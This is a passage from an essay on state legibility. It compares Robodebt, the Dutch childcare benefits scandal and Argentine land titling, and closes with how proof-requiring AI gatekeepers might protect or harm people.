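DeLong also questions Scott's choice of examples. Scott opened with German forestry, but he could have opened with England's agricultural revolution, in which systematic experiments taught farmers how to combine crops and nutrients for lasting high yields. A book of disasters can show how formal schemes fail, but not how often. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* objects to Scott's explanation of catastrophe by four conditions, comparing it to blaming a wildfire on undergrowth, drought, wind and "a committed arsonist". The arsonist is the authoritarian state, which the reviewer thinks Scott should have blamed first. This is a reasonable point about Soviet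 collectivisation, but it applies less well to the two scandals described below, which happened in democracies with courts and a free press.

The 2010 debate introduced by Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* contains DeLong's best example of how illegibility can harm people. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away soldiers he had trained and paid for. The landlords used them as thugs. After his cattle died, a tenant named Anoup wrote to his landlord, Flavius Apion, to beg for mercy and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. Justinian couldn't see what happened on Apion's estates, which protected Apion rather than his tenants. Better records might not have been enough, though, because Apion had once headed Justinian's administration.

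Other contributors disagreed about how far standards need state backing. The economist Donald Boudreaux pointed out that Social Security numbers let strangers check a borrower's history and so lend to him. Timothy Lee, a technology policy scholar, thought the important difference was between standards people adopt and standards a state imposes. Millions of organisations joined the internet because they wanted what was on it, and its protocols had beaten rival protocols.

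In reply, Scott conceded that standardisation can bring massive gains in wealth and freedom. He noted that creating a standard French citizen with equal rights was emancipating, though it also made Napoleon's mass conscription possible. He also said he did not defend all local practices, since they are often oppressive. His view of standardisation depended heavily on how coercive it was. At one extreme, speakers standardise and revise their language among themselves. At the other, colonial officials in Java labelled a loosely defined group "Chinese" and gave it separate courts, schools and headmen, and after about 60 years its members had adopted the identity. He also doubted that market choices are very free when one side is much richer.

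### Averaged incomes in Australia

In Australia, the benefit people could receive depended on their fortnightly earnings, while the tax office's records showed their annual earnings. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments by comparing the two. According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the scheme reached back to the financial year 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a person's annual earnings evenly over the period in which they worked or, often, the whole year.

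An invented case shows what averaging does. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $200. For fortnightly earnings y, as long as the result isn't negative, the benefit is

b(y) = 500 − 0.5 × max(0, y − 200)

A student works full time for 10 fortnights, earning $1,300 each fortnight, and claims no benefits. She then studies for 16 fortnights, earns nothing, reports this truthfully and receives $500 in benefits each fortnight. She is entitled to all of the $8,000 she receives.

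She earns $13,000 over the year, an average of $500 for each of the 26 fortnights. Averaging therefore treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight she was studying. At that income her benefit would have been $350, so she appears to have been overpaid by $150 in each of 16 fortnights. She gets a demand for $2,400 that she does not owe. Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned $500 every fortnight.

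The method went wrong for people whose work was irregular. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the data for the Commission, wrote for Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings over a whole year. People without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have stable earnings, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. To disprove a debt, a recipient might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier.

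Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly $4,000 each. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

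Many people noticed the mistake. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and could hardly believe that officials were doing it. Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected debts that relied on averaging. But the tribunal didn't publish its first-tier decisions, and the department chose not to appeal them, so each win cancelled one person's debt and left the method in use. The scheme ran until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful.

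The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) indicate where correction had failed. The Commission wanted officials to report significant tribunal rulings to their superiors, and the tribunal's successor to publish them. It wanted departments to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, but their warning didn't stop the scheme. The Commission also wanted proposals for new policies to state whether they need a change in the law, and departments to document the assumptions behind the savings they promise.

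False debts of this kind would not have occurred without income averaging, which was a bad simplification. But the law already contained a better formal rule, which tied benefits to fortnightly income. A gate that required evidence of the person's earnings in each fortnight would have blocked the student's debt, because no such evidence existed. In this case, a verifier with the right specification would have protected people better than the officials did.

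However, the same department would probably have commissioned the gate. It had promised large budget savings that depended on averaging. A gate with the specification "annual income divided by 26" would have passed every demand and issued a valid certificate for each.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch scandal involved a rule that the courts upheld for years. Parents could claim back most of the cost of childcare but had to pay a share themselves. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share, the tax office reclaimed the entire benefit for the year. Suppose care cost €12,000, the state paid €10,000 of it, and the mother could document only €1,900 of her own €2,000. Under a proportionate rule, the office would have reclaimed a few hundred euros at most, but it would have demanded all €10,000 under the actual rule.

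By the usual estimate, the tax office wrongly treated about 26,000 parents as fraudsters between 2005 and 2019, and the government later recognised considerably more victims. Many had low incomes or an immigrant background. Officials marked some parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which denied them an affordable repayment plan, and some lost their homes.

The tax office also used a risk-scoring system to choose which claims to inspect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A regulator can at least identify bias in a written list of inputs. An inspector who quietly picked out foreign surnames might have gone undetected for longer, which supports davidad's view of informal judgement. But the list didn't help parents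 while the office kept it secret.

Appeals didn't help parents much either, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. It later admitted that it had done so for too long. The national ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families as early as 2017. Parliament had demanded a crackdown in 2013, after reports that Bulgarian gangs were collecting Dutch benefits. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as the tax office, and the government resigned in January 2021.

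The formal rule deserves more of the blame here than in Australia. Officials applied it much as the courts told them to, and the law had no clause for hardship. A gatekeeper that checked each demand against the rule as the courts then read it would have approved the €10,000 demand. The court eventually remedied this by interpreting the statute to allow for proportionality, which means giving somebody discretion to weigh the size of the mistake against the size of the penalty.

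### Titles for squatters

The best evidence that formal categories can help people comes from land titles, partly because an Argentine law happened to create something close to an experiment. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, studied about 1,800 families who occupied wasteland outside Buenos Aires in 1981. The families thought the state owned the land, but it consisted of thirteen tracts with different private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law to buy out the owners and give the squatters titles. Eight owners or groups of owners accepted the money, and most of the squatters on their land received titles in 1989 or soon after. The other five went to court for more money, and only one of those cases had ended by the time of the study.

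Neighbours in almost identical circumstances therefore had a title or lacked one because of a stranger's decision. The researchers excluded families who had arrived after the owners made their decisions. To date each arrival, they asked where the family's first occupant was living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal against England in 1986, which they thought no Argentine could forget.

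Architects then rated the houses from outside. A title raised the overall quality score by 37 per cent and floor area by 12 per cent. Half of the untitled houses had good walls, and a title raised that share by 20 percentage points. Titled households averaged 5.11 members, compared with 6.06 in untitled ones, mostly because they took in fewer relatives. Children in families titled early were about 0.7 of a year less behind at school, and 53 per cent finished secondary school, compared with 26 per cent of children in untitled families. The schooling results are less secure than the housing ones, because the secondary-school estimate is imprecise and children in families titled later showed no such gain.

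The title seems to have helped mainly by making it worthwhile for families to build on land they knew they would keep. Only 4 per cent of the early-titled households had ever had a mortgage, and titling showed no effect on other forms of credit or on earnings. Many advocates of titling had expected it to work through credit instead; the economist Hernando de Soto argued that the poor could borrow against titled land and invest the money.

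Cameron, Whitney and Winters (2015), in *The effects of land titling on the urban poor*, reproduced these results and found that they held under other statistical methods, though they didn't have the raw survey data. They also found that the housing gains came mostly from households whose original squatter had at least a primary education.

Peru's much larger programme gave titles to more than 1.2 million urban households between 1996 and 2003. Field (2005), in *Property Rights and Investment in Urban Slums*, compared the change in housing investment among participants with the change among two groups of non-participants, and found that the rate of renovation rose by more than two-thirds. Field (2007), in *Entitled to Work*, used differences in when the programme reached each region and found that titles led adults to work substantially more hours, more of them outside the home, while children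 worked less. One explanation is that people without a title had to stay home to guard the house. The Argentine families may not have needed to, because the 1984 law had already made eviction unlikely. That would explain why their employment didn't change, though neither study tests this.

The Argentine register then became less accurate. *The Deregularization of Land Titles* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2016) reports a 2010 survey of 368 parcels that had been offered titles. On 28.8 per cent of them, the legal owner was no longer the real one. Among the parcels that had changed hands, through death, divorce, sale or squatting, the figure was 77.9 per cent. The likely reason is that lawyers and fees cost too much relative to the value of the land.

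One resident, Griselda, lived on a parcel still registered to her dead mother-in-law. She had separated from a violent husband, but they couldn't afford to divorce or to divide the land legally. He lived in a room at the back of the plot and still sometimes hit her. An up-to-date formal record might have helped her. Outdated records also make it risky to run a gatekeeper on official data, since a program that read this register in 2010 would have had the wrong owner for more than a quarter of the parcels.

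### What states do with better information

Researchers have also compared whole countries. In *The Art of Counting the Governed*, Lee and Zhang (2013) used census accuracy as a sign of how far a state's presence extends. They judged accuracy by the ages recorded, since about a fifth of a population should have an age ending in 0 or 5, and a much larger share suggests that people or census-takers were guessing. In later work, they linked more accurate counts to better tax collection and public goods. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, 2023) also ties the growth of taxation to what states know, using statistics from many countries and histories of Argentina and Chile.

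These comparisons are weaker evidence than the land titles, because a rich and well-run state can afford both a good census and good schools without the first causing the second. Information may also be less useful than its collectors hope. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) examines the land survey begun under Napoleon and argues that, in unstable political conditions, such knowledge may affect revenue only locally.

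It also matters who uses the information and for what. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, argues that rulers who know little about a region tend to leave it to local elites. As rulers learn to monitor local revenue, replacing those elites with direct agents of the state becomes more attractive, which gives rulers a reason to collect more information. For a tenant like Anoup, the end of a local lord's power might have been a relief. But the Spanish Crown wanted revenue, and raising more of it does not in itself benefit the people who pay it.

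### What separates the cases

The contrast arises partly because the titles gave people a claim they could use against neighbours, relatives and the state, while the debt notices gave the state a claim against people. This difference also makes land titling an imperfect test of formal categories in general. The Argentine families received secure possession of valuable land, and some of the gain would presumably have followed from any credible promise not to evict them, even without a register.

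The squatters also helped draw the categories. They had divided the wasteland into regular plots to stop it from becoming a shantytown, and the province later issued titles to those plots, although their boundaries cut across the old tracts. Robodebt falsely assumed steady earnings for people who had already reported what they earned. Frontline staff could have passed on what these people knew, and the Royal Commission recommended that departments genuinely consult frontline staff when designing new programmes.

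Being able to leave seems to protect people only when they lose little by leaving. Nobody could escape Robodebt by giving up benefits, because the debts were for past years. The Argentine families could let their titles lapse and stay in their homes, but Griselda's case shows what they could lose by doing so.

People could appeal in both scandals, but in Australia an appeal could succeed without changing the rule, and in the Netherlands the highest court defended the rule. An appeals process therefore needs someone with the power to revise the category and a way to apply the result of one successful case to everyone else in the same position.

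The cost of mistakes may matter most, because it determines whether anyone looks for them. Suppose a notice costs an agency $20 to send, and half of the people who receive a false demand for $2,400 pay it because they can't find their old payslips. On these invented figures, each false notice earns the agency $1,180 on average, so an agency judged on its savings has no reason to find out how many of its notices are false. Australia eventually agreed to repay the money and add $112 million in compensation, less than $300 for each person. It agreed to pay another $475 million in 2025, ten years after the scheme began. The officials who had designed the scheme did not bear the cost.

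None of these conditions requires less formality. The Royal Commission recommended that departments publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and that the government consider creating a body to audit such systems. It also recommended more social workers and more face-to-face help.

### From welfare offices to gatekeepers

The most important difference between a gatekeeper and a welfare office is where the burden of proof falls. Robodebt raised a debt and left the student to disprove it. Under a gatekeeper, an AI must supply proof before it can act. This rule protects the student from a debt the AI can't prove, but it would also withhold a benefit if the AI couldn't prove she was entitled to it. Whether a gatekeeper protects or harms her therefore depends on which actions the designers decide need a certificate.

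Gatekeepers usually act before the event, which can prevent harm that no later appeal could undo but can also make harm harder to see. The student at least received a letter that she could take to a tribunal. If a housing gate blocks an AI's proposal to give a family a flat, the family may never learn of the proposal. An appeal would be possible only if the gate recorded its refusals and somebody told the people affected.

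The faster a gate decides cases, the more people a mistake can harm before anyone corrects it. If a gate wrongly refuses 2 per cent of 1,000 cases a day and the first appeal takes six months, about 3,600 people will have suffered the same mistake before anyone rules on it. Those cases would need reopening, but correcting the specification would fix every later decision at once, whereas a ministry might need years to retrain its staff. A certificate also states its assumptions, which could give an appellant specific claims to challenge, although an official who believes that a program has proved a decision correct may be less willing to listen.

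A company could also run the gatekeeper, and this is the case with the least historical evidence. Customers may be able to go elsewhere, and rival standards may compete, as Lee hopes. Scott replied that large firms work hard to escape such competition, and a clinic served by a single depot has no more choice than a taxpayer. Public scrutiny also differs. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) notes that the Robodebt inquiry obtained over 958,000 documents from the Australian government and heard 115 witnesses. The clinics could not order such an inquiry into a depot's software. A court or regulator could demand the records if the law gave it that power and the contract had required somebody to keep them.
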